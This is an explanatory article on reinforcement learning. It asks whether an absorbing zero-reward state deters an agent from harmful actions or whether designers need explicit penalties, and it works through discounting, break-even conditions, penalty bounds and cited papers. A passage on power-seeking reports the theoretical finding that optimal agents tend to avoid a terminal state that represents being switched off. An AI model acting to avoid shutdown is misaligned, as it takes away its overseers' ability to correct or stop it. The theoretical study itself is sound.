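# Absorbing zero-reward states in reinforcement learning and whether they deter harmful actions

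## What an absorbing zero-reward state is

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The reward is a number that the task's designer assigns to what happens. Some tasks contain an absorbing state, which the agent can never leave, and often every reward after entering it is 0. A robot rewarded for delivering parcels is in roughly this position if it drives off a pier and sinks, because nothing it does afterwards can get a parcel delivered.

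An absorbing state that gives no reward (a zero state, for short) may deter an agent from harmful actions. If a harmful action leads to a zero state, an agent that maximizes reward has something to lose by taking that action. But the loss may be too small to deter it, in which case the designer would have to add an explicit penalty. And an agent that can learn about the loss only by experiencing it will do the harm first. These are separate problems, and distinguishing them requires precise terms.

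### States, policies and returns

Reinforcement learning usually models a problem as a Markov decision process, which the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* presents as a loop. At each time step, the agent is in a state s and picks an action a. One step later, it receives a reward r and enters a new state s′. A single function, p(s′, r | s, a), gives the probability of each combination of next state and reward. "Markov" means that the state contains everything about the past that affects the future.

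A policy is the agent's way of behaving, written π(a | s): the probability that it picks action a when it is in state s. What the agent tries to maximize is the return, the sum of the rewards from a given step on, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and each additional step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ. In an example from the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), γ is 0.99, and a reward of 1 at the end of a task counts for 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. At γ = 0, the agent is myopic and maximizes only its next reward.

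Two averages of the return do most of the work in what follows. The value of a state, v(s) = E[G | s], is the return the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows its policy. The action value, Q(s, a) = E[G | s, a], is the return it can expect if it starts in s, takes action a, and follows its policy afterwards. Since the return is the next reward plus γ times the return after that, the action value splits the same way:

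Q(s, a) = E[r + γv(s′)]

In every state, an optimal policy picks an action with the highest action value, assuming the agent chooses optimally afterwards. The action value combines the immediate reward, r, with the value of the next state, v(s′). Entering an absorbing zero-reward state makes v(s′) zero but leaves r unchanged, so the agent keeps the reward for the action that led there and loses any reward it would have received later.

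### Why ending and earning nothing have the same value

Many tasks end in a terminal state, such as the end of a game or a robot's arrival at the exit of a maze. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats the end of a task as entry into an absorbing state, which leads only to itself and gives only rewards of 0, so that the same mathematics covers tasks that stop and tasks that go on forever. If an agent receives rewards of 1, 1, 1 before the task stops, the total is 3, and the endless zeros that follow in the absorbing state don't change it. With a discount factor γ, the sum is 1 + γ + γ² with or without the zeros.

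The general formula for absorbing states gives the same result. A state that gives a reward of r at every step forever has the value r + γr + γ²r + …, which equals r/(1−γ) when γ is below 1. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) uses this relation to assign values to terminal states. When r = 0, the value is 0 for every such γ, whereas r = −1 with γ = 0.99 gives −100.

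The end of an episode can also be represented in other ways. *A Notation for Markov Decision Processes* (2015) gives the terminal absorbing state exactly one action, which leads back to the same state with a reward of 0, so the agent has no decisions left to make. *Unifying task specification in reinforcement learning* (2016) replaces the extra state with a discount that is set for each transition and is 0 on the last one. That last transition may take the agent back to its starting point, but the rewards it receives from then on don't count towards the return of the episode that just ended.

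Martin, Everitt and Hutter proved a more general version in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) for AIXI and related agents. AIXI is a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment. They compared an environment that at some point stops sending the agent observations and rewards with one that instead sends the same "death" signal forever, with reward 0. Every policy has the same value in both, because the additional terms in the sum are all 0. Any ending is therefore equivalent to an absorbing state with reward 0, even if no designer specified that reward.

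The equivalence applies only to value. Switching a robot off and leaving it in an empty room where it earns no reward have the same v and Q, even though they are very different events for the robot's owner.

### Time limits, resets and single lives

A run can stop without reaching a terminal state. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024) describes an open-source library of standard training environments that distinguishes termination from truncation. A run terminates when the agent reaches a state that ends the task, such as winning or crashing, and is truncated when the experimenter's time limit stops a run that could have continued. The learning algorithm should count the future as worth 0 after termination, but use its estimate of the last state's value after truncation. The paper gives the example of a car race over a fixed number of laps. If the finish line terminates the run,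 the agent loses nothing by crossing it at full speed, even if the car would hit the wall a moment later. If the finish line truncates the run, the agent has a reason to drive as if the race went on.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the same distinction with a small task that includes a dangerous action. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for a reward of 0 or jump to state B for a reward of 1. It cannot leave B, and every step there gives a reward of -1. The run ends after a fixed number of steps. The best policy is to wait in A until the last step and then jump, which an agent can learn if its inputs include the remaining time. So a state with no exit deters the agent only to the extent that there is time left to spend in it. Similarly, a simulated one-legged hopper that received the remaining time as an input learned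 to throw itself forward and fall as the run ended.

Termination means that future reward stops counting in the agent's objective, and it doesn't require anyone to restart the simulator. In the experiments of *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent that breaks a constraint keeps moving in the same simulation, but the violation multiplies its discount by a factor that shrinks as the violation grows. A factor of 0 would cut off all later reward, though the formula in those experiments comes close to 0 without reaching it.

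In ordinary training, the simulator puts the agent back at the start after every episode, so a zero-reward state is permanent only within an episode. In *Leave no Trace* (2017), an agent that reaches an irreversible state stays in it until it calls for a "hard reset", an outside intervention that the paper treats as often impractical beyond simulation. Farrahi and Mahmood (2025), in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic*, removed the resets from a simulated reaching task and found that a widely used learning algorithm explored poorly and either learned much more slowly or failed.

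*You Only Live Once* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) studies the extreme case, in which an agent has one long trial, with no resets or human help, to complete a task in a setting that differs from its earlier experience. The paper's example is a rescue robot in a collapsed building. It assumes that success is the only state the agent cannot leave, so the agent can recover from any mistake. The setting therefore has no absorbing zero-reward state for the agent to avoid.

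### Traps, points of no return and the effective horizon

A trap is a set of states from which the agent can never again reach the rest of the environment. A zero state is a trap consisting of a single state with reward 0. State B in the jumping task is also a trap, but its reward is −1. An environment is ergodic if the agent can get from every state to every other, so an ergodic environment has no traps. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* includes an example of failure in an ergodic environment. A robot that collects empty cans earns −3 if it lets its battery run flat, but somebody rescues and recharges it, and it goes back to work.

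Much theory assumes ergodicity, but Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, object that this removes all danger from the problem. A common standard for a learner is that its performance should eventually match the best possible performance from its current state. A trapped agent easily meets this standard, because no policy could do better from there. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives this as one of the reasons for assuming ergodic environments.

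The decisive mistake may also come some time before the harm. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) calls a state irrecoverable if it is not yet a safety violation but every possible sequence of actions from it leads to one. Its example is a car that has not hit the pedestrian ahead but is too fast and too close to stop in time. An engineer can usually list the violations, but listing the irrecoverable states is harder because it requires knowing how the system moves.

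How much an agent loses in a trap depends on how far ahead its rewards carry weight. Cohen and colleagues define the effective horizon as the number of steps after which the remaining share of the total discount weight falls below a small threshold. With a constant γ, that share after k steps is γᵏ. At γ = 0.99, it is about 37% after 100 steps and 1% after 459. The usual rule of thumb for the horizon is 1/(1−γ) steps, which is 100 for this γ and also equals the discounted sum of a reward of 1 per step forever. At γ = 0.9, the rule gives 10 steps, and a reward at step 50 hardly affects the agent's choice.

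### A running example

The simplest case that contains the whole problem has one state with a decision in it.

| In state | Action | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | safe | 1 | s |
| s | harmful | 10, once | zero state |
| zero state | any | 0 | zero state |

The agent can take the safe action repeatedly and earn 1 each time, or it can take the harmful action, earn 10, and never earn anything again. By taking the harmful action, it gives up its continuation value, which is the value it would have kept by staying out of the zero-reward state. The harmful action is the worse choice exactly when the stream of safe rewards is worth more than 10.

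Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, analyse a similar environment, which they call "perilous". One action is harmless and gives a reward of 1. The other gives 2, but has a one-in-two chance of ending the interaction each time the agent takes it. They weight the reward at step t by 1/2ᵗ. An agent that always takes the harmless action receives 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which is 1. An agent that always takes the risky action receives the reward at step t only if none of its first t actions ends the interaction, which has probability 1/2ᵗ. Step t therefore contributes 2 × 1/4ᵗ on average, and the expected total is only 2/3. Unlike the running example, where the fatal step gives the full reward of 10, the perilous environment gives no reward on the fatal step, which favours caution.

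The table does not record the harm. "Harmful" is a label for human readers, and an agent that maximizes its return would behave the same way if the two labels were swapped. The reward defines the agent's goal, so an injury to a bystander affects the agent's choice only if the injury changes the rewards the agent receives or the states it moves to. In the running example, the injury affects the choice only through the transition. If the harmful action gave a reward of 10 and led back to s, the best policy would be to repeat it forever.

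### Three meanings of "deters"

The claim that the zero-reward state deters the harmful action can mean that the optimal policy avoids the action. Whether it does depends on the rewards, transitions and γ, not on whether any agent learns to avoid the action, and one can check it by hand. Some of the theory concerns agents that don't need to learn about their environment. One of the agents that Martin and colleagues analyse knows its true environment from the start.

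The claim can also mean that a learning algorithm learns the avoiding policy through repeated trials. Even when the calculation favours avoidance, the agent must encounter the danger, or something that informs it of the danger, and the algorithm must register a long absence of reward as a loss. Thomas and colleagues note that model-free algorithms, which learn values directly from experience without a model of the environment, typically have to commit some violations before they learn to avoid them. In a simulator with resets, these violations use computing time.

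It can also mean that the agent avoids the action at its first real opportunity, when the bystander is a person and nobody can restart the run. The agent then has no experience of the fatal step to learn from, so something else must hold it back, such as a model that predicts the outcome, data from another setting, or a human supervisor.

An agent can satisfy one of these and fail another. Suppose that in the running example γ is so close to 1 that the safe action is clearly optimal, and that an agent that knows nothing yet picks its first action at random. Half the time it takes the reward of 10, does the harm, and enters the zero state. With resets, it will very likely learn to choose the safe action within a few hundred episodes. Without resets, it stays in the zero state, and its behaviour from then on is faultless by the standard that Cohen and colleagues describe. Conversely, if γ is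 low enough that the 10 is worth taking, an agent that imitates a cautious human may still avoid the harmful action for reasons unrelated to the zero state.

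## The case that losing all future reward deters by itself

On the simplest view, an absorbing zero-reward state can deter harmful actions without an added penalty, because an agent that enters it loses all the reward it would have earned later. If that loss is large enough, the optimal policy avoids the harmful action, because taking it would yield a lower return than avoiding it.

### The break-even point

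Let the safe action in the running example pay r at every step, and let the harmful action pay g once before the agent enters the zero state. An agent that always takes the safe action has a return of r/(1−γ). An agent that takes the harmful action earns g and then nothing. Avoiding the harm is therefore optimal when

g < r/(1−γ)

With r = 1 and g = 10, this holds once γ exceeds 0.9. At 0.9 both actions are worth 10. At 0.95 the safe action is worth 20, and at 0.99 it is worth 100.

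If the agent collects safe rewards for k steps and then takes the 10, its return is (1−γᵏ) · r/(1−γ) + γᵏ · g. This is a weighted average of the two values just compared, so it can't exceed the larger of them. An agent with no reason to do the harm now will therefore have no reason to do it later, provided that r and γ stay the same and the agent doesn't run out of time, as it does in the jumping task of Pardo and colleagues.

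One argument for this view is that the condition depends only on the ratio of g to r. A designer who multiplies every reward by 1,000 doesn't have to recalculate anything, because the loss grows by the same factor. Another is that the agent can't make up the loss. It could earn back 50 points lost in a task that continues, but it can't earn anything in the zero state.

### When the loss is only a risk

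Many harmful actions don't end the agent's prospects for certain. A delivery robot that takes a short cut across a playground may do so for weeks before its operator notices and scraps it. Suppose, then, that the harmful action pays g each time, leads to the zero state with probability p, and otherwise leads back to s. The value H of always taking it satisfies H = g + γ(1−p)H, so H = g/(1−γ(1−p)). Comparing this with r/(1−γ) shows that avoidance is optimal when

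g/r < 1 + γp/(1−γ)

The same threshold applies to an agent that considers taking the risk just once. The agent gains an extra g − r but risks losing the safe rewards from the next step on, which are worth γr/(1−γ), or 19r at γ = 0.95. If the loss is certain, the extra gain must exceed 19r to outweigh it, so the zero state deters any g up to 20r. If the risk is 1%, the expected loss is 0.19r, and the zero state deters g only up to 1.19r.

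The table gives the largest harmful gain that the zero state deters, as a multiple of the safe reward.

| γ | Certain loss | 10% risk | 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.9 | 1.09 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 2.9 | 1.19 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10.9 | 1.99 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 100.9 | 10.99 |

Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, interpret the discount factor as the probability that the episode continues for another step. On this reading, a constant known danger has the same effect on value as ordinary discounting, which is why a small risk deters so little. If an agent with a γ of 0.95 accepts a 1% risk at every step, its effective γ is 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9405, so the danger makes it only slightly more short-sighted. With a γ of 0.95, the agent looks about 20 steps ahead, and its chance of surviving 20 risky steps is 82%. Its chance of surviving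 459 of them is only 1%, but rewards that far ahead are negligible after discounting. The agent can therefore be almost certain to end up in the zero state and still maximize its objective by continuing to take the risk.

A defender of the view can answer that the designer should raise γ or make detection more likely, and the table shows that both work. The zero state can also limit harm without deterring it. If the loss is certain, an undeterred agent does the harm once and can earn nothing from repeating it. With a 1% risk each time, though, it takes the harmful action 100 times on average before it reaches the zero state.

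### Whether the agent is paid for the fatal step

In the formulas so far, the agent keeps g even if the action proves fatal. But in Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, the agent doesn't receive the reward of 2 for a risky step that ends the interaction, so always taking the risk is worth only 2/3, compared with 1 for always playing safe.

The result changes if the environment gives the reward of 2 before ending the interaction. Wyeth and Hutter don't calculate this version, but it changes only one factor in their sum. The agent now receives the reward at step t if its first t − 1 actions didn't end the interaction, which has probability 1/2ᵗ⁻¹ instead of 1/2ᵗ. This doubles every term, so the risky policy is worth 4/3. The optimal agent now takes the risk, even though the rewards, the danger and the discounting are the same.

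In general, cancelling the reward on the fatal step replaces g with (1−p)g, so the zero state deters the harmful action when

g/r < (1 + γp/(1−γ)) / (1−p)

In the perilous environment, where γ and p are both 1/2, the threshold is 1.5 if the agent is rewarded on the fatal step and 3 if it isn't. The actual ratio of risky to safe reward is 2, so the risk deters the agent only in the second case. When the risk is small, the difference hardly matters. At γ = 0.95, a 1% risk deters gains up to 1.19 times the safe reward if the fatal step is rewarded and 1.20 times if it isn't. But if the fatal step gives no reward, the threshold grows without limit as p approaches 1. An action that is certain to be fatal is then worth exactly 0, so any positive safe reward is better. Removing the reward of 10 in the running example would make the safe action optimal even at γ = 0.1.

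A designer who relies on the zero state therefore has good reason to withhold the reward for the step that leads there. Common test environments differ on this. *SafeExplorer* (2026), which trains simulated robots to avoid falls and similar failures, lists the last-step rewards for three of them. The four-legged Ant still receives its bonus of 1 for being healthy, minus penalties for movement and contact. The robot dog Go1 receives 0, and HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, receives an explicit penalty of 1.

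### A proof for agents that know their environment

Martin and colleagues proved that an optimal agent avoids certain death in a setting where the fatal step gives no reward. After each action, the agent normally receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. The probabilities of the possible percepts may add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability that no percept arrives. The agent chooses each action based on its percepts so far, so it can't act again without a new one, and Martin and colleagues define this as death.

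They prove in Theorem 5 that such a death is equivalent to an absorbing state with zero reward. The proof adds a death percept with a reward of 0 and assigns it exactly the missing probability, which leaves the value of every policy unchanged.

Lemma 6 shows that an action certain to be fatal has value 0, because no percept can follow it and so every reward in the sum has probability 0. Theorem 7 assumes only that rewards are bounded and never negative, and that the agent always has at least one action whose value isn't 0. Ruling out negative rewards is essential because an agent with only negative rewards would do better to die. It also means that no value is negative, so the action with nonzero value must be worth more than the fatal one. An optimal agent that knows its true environment will therefore never choose certain immediate death.

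The theorem places no further condition on γ and no limit on how tempting the harm may be. It looks stronger than the break-even condition because of when the reward arrives. In the running example, the harmful action produces a percept with a reward of 10 before the agent's rewards end, so Theorem 7 doesn't apply to it, and at γ = 0.5 the optimal agent takes the action.

The theorem also does not apply to an action that is not certain to be fatal. If the risky action in the perilous environment gave a reward of 4 instead of 2, always taking it would have a value of 4/3, even with no reward on the fatal step. The agent would then accept a 50% chance of death at every step, even though all the rewards were positive and it knew its environment perfectly. Martin and colleagues analyse agents that no computer could run, and they warn against expecting all agents to behave the same way.

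### Rules enforced by ending reward

Some researchers use the same mechanism to make agents obey rules. In *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) consider an agent that must maximize its reward while keeping its total cost, such as the number of times it steps into lava, within a limit. They turn this into a problem without a separate constraint by sending the agent to an absorbing state, with a termination reward rₑ, once its total cost exceeds the limit. Until then, nothing changes. They prove that if rₑ is small enough, the optimal policy for the new problem is the best policy that satisfies the original constraint.

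This result comes close to supporting the view, but "small enough" may mean well below zero. A reward of exactly 0 suffices only if ordinary rewards are high enough. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) interpret the result this way in *CaT* and point out that a designer can add a constant to every reward until the lowest one is high enough.

Sun and colleagues also distinguish cases where the rule changes the best policy from cases where it doesn't. If lava lies on the shortest path to the goal, the best policy without the rule goes through it. A walking robot, however, has a reason not to fall even without the rule, because it makes no further progress once it falls. A robot that stays upright is therefore weak evidence that termination deters.

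They also argue for termination because it spares the agent from learning how to behave in places where it should never be. Suppose that the environment is deterministic and that the agent can't leave the forbidden region once it has entered. In the worst case, any method that works on the original problem then loses at least |S|/(|S| − |S_c| + 1) times as much reward during learning as a suitable method does on the terminated one, where |S| is the number of states and |S_c| is the number of forbidden states. With 100 states, 50 of them forbidden, the factor is about 2.

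*CaT*, short for "Constraints as Terminations", is a method for training walking robots that lets a violation cost only part of the future. The agent maximizes the expected value of

Σₜ ( ∏ₖ₌₀ᵗ γ(1−δₖ) ) rₜ

where δₖ is the probability that reward ends at step k. A violation multiplies the reward for the current step, and every reward after it, by 1 − δ. If δ = 1, the agent is in effect in a zero state, and the fatal step is unpaid.

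Why not set δ to 1 for every violation? Chane-Sane and colleagues object that the agent would then learn nothing from being in a forbidden region, because every action there would be worth 0, including those that lead out of it. They make δ depend on the size of the violation instead:

δ = maxᵢ pᵢᵐᵃˣ · min(cᵢ⁺/cᵢᵐᵃˣ, 1)

For each rule i, cᵢ⁺ is the amount by which the agent exceeds the limit, cᵢᵐᵃˣ is a moving average of the largest recent violations, and pᵢᵐᵃˣ is a cap the designer chooses. If the cap is 0.25 and a joint exceeds its torque limit by half of cᵢᵐᵃˣ, then δ is 0.125, and the robot loses an eighth of its reward for this step and all later ones. Because the formula takes the maximum over all rules, a robot that is breaking one rule badly loses nothing more by breaking another slightly.

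The cap is 1 for the most dangerous violations, such as hitting the ground with a knee. For other violations, it rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. If γ = 0.95 and an action always breaks a rule by the maximum amount, the break-even condition implies that losing future reward deters the action when its reward is up to about 2 times the safe reward with a cap of 0.05, or up to about 7.7 times with a cap of 0.25.

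*Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies CaT to capturing tumbling objects and gives two reasons for choosing it. First, the agent loses reward at the step where it hits something too hard, so it can't make up for it by behaving well at other steps, as it could if the rule limited only the total impact. Second, the designer can impose many different rules and tune only the cap for each one.

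In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, the corresponding quantity is the probability α of continuing, which plays the part of 1 − δ. The reward becomes αr and the discount becomes γα. The paper shows what problem this solves. Imagine drawing a random step T, with probability (1−γ)γᵀ, and paying the agent its reward for that step only if it has survived every step up to and including T. The agent maximizes this expected payment, subject to the condition that its probability of surviving must be at least some level ρ. One can enforce the condition by adding a suitable constant to the reward, because adding κ to every reward raises the objective by exactly

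κ × (probability of surviving step T)

In CaT, Chane-Sane and colleagues assume that rewards are non-negative. They don't consider this restrictive, because a designer can add a constant to any reward that has a lower bound. In an ordinary discounted problem that never ends, adding a constant doesn't change the best policy. But with an absorbing zero-reward state, the agent receives the constant only until it enters that state, so adding it strengthens the deterrent.

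Each component of the reward must be non-negative, as well as the total. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) replaces penalties with bounded rewards for good behaviour, because termination would shrink penalties as well as rewards.

The survival-based experiments set α to e^(−λc), where c is the size of the violation and λ reaches 0.2. At λ = 0.2, a violation of size 1 leaves the agent with 82% of its later reward, and ten such violations leave it with 14%. The paper acknowledges that this discourages an action without prohibiting it.

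### What most reward functions favour

These arguments all start from a given reward function, but Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, ask what optimal agents would do under most reward functions. They consider agents that maximize their average reward per step over an unlimited future, which corresponds to a γ of 1. A single finite reward doesn't affect this average, however large it is. In the running example, the harmful action gives a long-run average of 0 and the safe action gives 1, so the agent would choose the safe action for any finite g.

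"Most" here refers to the possible ways of assigning a reward function's rewards to the states. An agent tends to do something if, for any reward function, doing it is optimal in at least as many of these arrangements as not doing it. Suppose an agent can settle permanently in one of three states, A, B or "off", and the rewards 0, 1 and 2 are distributed among them. "Off" gets the highest reward in two of the six possible arrangements. In the other four, the best policy is to settle in A or B, so the agent must never enter "off", because it can't leave.

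Turner and colleagues prove this for finite environments in general. Their example is the video game *Pac-Man*, which enters a "game over" state when a ghost catches the player. A player that stays alive can reach thousands of other situations in which it could remain. Average-optimal policies therefore tend to avoid immediate death, even though most of the reward functions considered don't resemble the game's score.

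The theorem supports the view that a zero state is enough only indirectly, because it does not fix the terminal state's reward at 0. In two of the six arrangements above, "off" is the best state. The agent tends to avoid "off" because there are more alternatives outside it, and the theorem would apply equally if being off gave a high reward in some arrangements. If the terminal reward is fixed at 0 and another state gives a positive reward forever, the average reward outside is higher, so no theorem about most reward functions is needed.

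The count also weights every arrangement equally, whereas designers choose their reward functions with a purpose, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. Their proof covers only optimal policies, though *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the argument to a wide range of other decision procedures. Average-optimal agents also tend to avoid a terminal state that represents being switched off by their designers, so the tendency is not specific to harm.

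### Agents with little to lose

The deterrent is limited because the zero state can only take away reward the agent would otherwise have received. If γ = 0.99 and the safe action gives a reward of 1 per step, the agent has 100 to lose. If the safe action gives 0.05 per step, the agent has only 5 to lose, and a single reward of 10 for a harmful action is worth taking. A delivery robot that has lost all its parcels and can't earn any more reward has nothing to lose. Martin and colleagues exclude this situation by assuming that some action has a value other than 0. They consider it uninteresting because the agent has no meaningful choice. But it may be the most dangerous case for a bystander, since any reward for doing harm, however small, is then enough to make the harm worthwhile to the agent.

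Danger from other sources also weakens the deterrent. Suppose that at γ = 0.99 the agent has a 5% chance of being destroyed at every step, whatever it does. By the reasoning of Fedus and colleagues, it should value its future as if γ were 0.9405. Its safe rewards are then worth about 17r instead of 100r, so a harmful gain of 20r becomes worth taking.

The same problem arises when an agent can no longer avoid the zero state. If a car is moving too fast to stop in time and every collision leads to a zero state, its future reward is 0 whether it hits a pedestrian or a fence. The loss of future reward therefore gives it no reason to steer towards the fence.

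## The case for adding an explicit penalty

An explicit penalty can favor steering for the fence when the car is going too fast to stop. If the penalty is 1,000 for hitting the pedestrian and 10 for hitting the fence, the fence is the better choice, however little reward the agent has left to lose.

Those who favour penalties see the zero state as a special case that designers have no particular reason to choose. Earning zero forever is a heavy loss in a task that gives a reward of 5 per step, but it is the best outcome available in one that gives a reward of -1 per step to encourage short routes. On this view, the designer should work out how low the reward for harm must be in the given environment and set it there.

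Designers have long penalized failure. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) note that the penalty is usually a heuristic, and ask when it guarantees that the optimal policy is safe. Answering that requires a bound on how much reward the agent can gain before the failure occurs.

### How large a cost is large enough

Thomas and colleagues derive such a bound for deterministic environments. The designer lists the states that count as safety violations. An agent that enters one stays there and receives −C at every step, so C = 0 gives an absorbing zero-reward state. An action is unsafe if it leads to a violation or to an irrecoverable state. Ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and a violation follows an unsafe action within H steps.

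Their Lemma 3.1 compares the best that can follow an unsafe action with the worst that need follow a safe one. After an unsafe action, the agent earns at most r_max for H steps and then −C forever, which gives a return of at most

(r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ) / (1 − γ)

After a safe action, the agent can stay clear of violations forever. Even if it earns only the minimum at every step, its return is r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is therefore better whenever

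r_max(1 − γᴴ) − Cγᴴ < r_min

Solving for C gives the lemma:

C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max

If the penalty is above this bound, every unsafe action is worse than every safe action in the same state, so an optimal policy that starts in a safe state never causes a violation.

The paper defines the delay as the time from an irrecoverable state to the violation, but the proof starts counting one step earlier, at the action that leads into that state. With the delay as defined, the exponent should be one larger, though this hardly changes the result at γ = 0.99.

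In the running example, r_max is 10, r_min is 1 and H is 1. At γ = 0.5, the lemma requires a penalty above 8 per step. A penalty of exactly 8, starting one step after the harmful action, lowers that action's value from 10 to 2, which equals the value of the safe rewards. At γ = 0.95, the bound is about −0.5, so the agent would have reason to avoid the absorbing state even if it received a small reward there.

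### When a cost of zero is enough

Setting C to 0 in the lemma shows when it guarantees that a plain zero state suffices:

r_min > (1 − γᴴ) · r_max

For H = 1, this is the break-even condition from the running example, with r_min as the safe reward and r_max as the harmful gain. A longer delay makes the condition stricter. For example, an agent that controls a pump might get more output by running it above its pressure limit. The agent gains one step of extra output if the pump bursts at once, but if the pump takes 100 steps to burst, the agent collects the extra output 100 times, and by then discounting has reduced the weight of all the reward it loses to 37%.

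The table gives the lemma's requirements at γ = 0.99. The last two columns assume that ordinary rewards range from 0 to 1, and show the necessary penalty first as an amount per step and then as a single amount at the moment of the violation.

| Steps from act to harm | Zero suffices if r_min exceeds | Cost per step | Single penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% of r_max | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| 10 | 9.6% of r_max | 0.11 | 10.6 |
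| 100 | 63% of r_max | 1.73 | 173 |
| 500 | 99.3% of r_max | 151 | 15,120 |

A plain zero state passes the test in any task whose worst reward is more than 1% of its best, provided the violation happens immediately. If the violation takes 100 steps, the zero state will pass in few tasks.

A zero state that fails the test can still deter unsafe actions, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose a delivery robot's rewards range from 0 to 1. Since r_min is 0, the lemma's condition never holds for a plain zero state, whatever the delay. But if the robot's usual route gives a reward of 0.8 per step, staying on it is worth 80. A forbidden short cut that gives a reward of 1 per step for 10 steps and then ends all reward is worth 9.6, so the zero state deters the robot. The condition fails anyway because it also has to cover a robot that behaves safely and earns nothing forever.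 It is also stricter than deterrence requires, since it guarantees that every safe action is better than the unsafe one, while an optimal policy avoids the unsafe action if even one safe action is better. A designer who knows only the range of the rewards has to use the worst case, but one who knows what good safe behaviour earns can compare the two returns directly.

The lemma does support the claim that zero has no special status. Moving r_max to the other side gives

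r_max + C > (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ

The left side is the best ordinary reward minus the reward in the absorbing state. It must exceed the range of ordinary rewards, scaled up to account for the delay. The condition does not depend on where zero lies on the reward scale.

### A single penalty at the moment of failure

Massiani and colleagues penalize the agent once, when it reaches a failure state, and then move it to an absorbing state. They assume that the environment is deterministic and that failure occurs within T steps once it becomes unavoidable. They prove that there is always a finite penalty above which every optimal policy avoids failure whenever possible and earns as much as any safe policy can. In the running example at γ = 0.5, their formula gives a threshold of 16, which matches the penalty of 8 per step from Lemma 3.1, since 8/(1 − 0.5) = 16.

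The threshold contains the factor 1/γᵀ, so it grows exponentially with the time to failure, T. An agent that looks 10 steps ahead may therefore need an enormous penalty to deter it from an action that leads to failure 100 steps later.

In theory, setting the penalty far above the threshold does no harm, because an agent that never fails never receives it. Its return is the same whether the penalty is 17 or 17 million. Massiani and colleagues add that the result extends to failures that don't end the task, provided the penalty is large enough to also offset any reward the agent can collect afterwards. This is an advantage over the zero state, which deters only by ending reward. If a robot can break a window and carry on working, it loses no reward without a penalty, but a large enough penalty can still make breaking the window worse than avoiding it.

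The time limit T is a stronger assumption than it looks. In a smooth mathematical model of a pole balanced on its end, the pole can take arbitrarily long to fall if it starts close enough to upright. Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption excludes such models, but argue that these models are often unrealistic because real systems fail sooner than the models predict.

### When safe actions carry some risk

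The guarantees so far depend on the agent being able to avoid failure with certainty. Massiani and colleagues give a small example of what goes wrong when the designer accepts some risk. The agent can stay where it is and earn nothing, or take an action that earns 1 and leads to failure. The designer would accept the second action 10% of the time. With the example's discount factor of 0.1, the optimal agent always takes that action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every frequency is equally good for the agent, so no penalty makes it settle on 10%.

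Thomas and colleagues outline, but do not test, an extension of their lemma to random environments. The designer chooses a risk level p, and an action is unsafe if the probability of a violation is at least p even with the best behaviour afterwards. They assume that after an unsafe action, a violation occurs within H steps with probability at least q. Their inequalities have a usable solution only if qγᴴ is greater than p, but they note that q can't be greater than p. So if r_max is positive, no cost of zero or more satisfies the inequalities.

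If the limit on the risk of a violation is 10%, an action with a 9.9% risk is safe and one with a 10% risk is unsafe. Raising the penalty lowers the value of both actions by almost the same amount. If the riskier action also causes its violations later, discounting can cancel the difference.

### The Minmax penalty

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) defines a policy as safe if it makes the probability of an unsafe ending as low as it can be from every state, even if that probability isn't zero. The paper looks for the Minmax penalty, which is the mildest penalty that makes the optimal policy safe for every set of task rewards within given limits. Its tasks have no discounting and always end, either in an acceptable goal state or in an unsafe one.

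Their formula uses two properties of the environment. The diameter is the largest number of steps that the agent can take on average to reach an ending, over all starting states and all policies that are sure to end. The controllability measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. For any two policies, one finds the state from which their chances of a safe ending differ most. The smallest such difference over all pairs of policies is the controllability. It is 1 in a deterministic environment and approaches 0 as chance takes over. (Read literally, the definition gives 0 whenever two policies are equally safe, so it has to leave out such pairs.) The Minmax penalty is the lower of r_min and

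(r_min − r_max) × diameter / controllability

The penalty should be harsher for long tasks, because the agent can save more by ending them early. It should also be harsher when the agent has little control over the risk. If the safer policy reduces the risk by only 10 percentage points, choosing it lowers the agent's expected penalty by only a tenth of the full amount.

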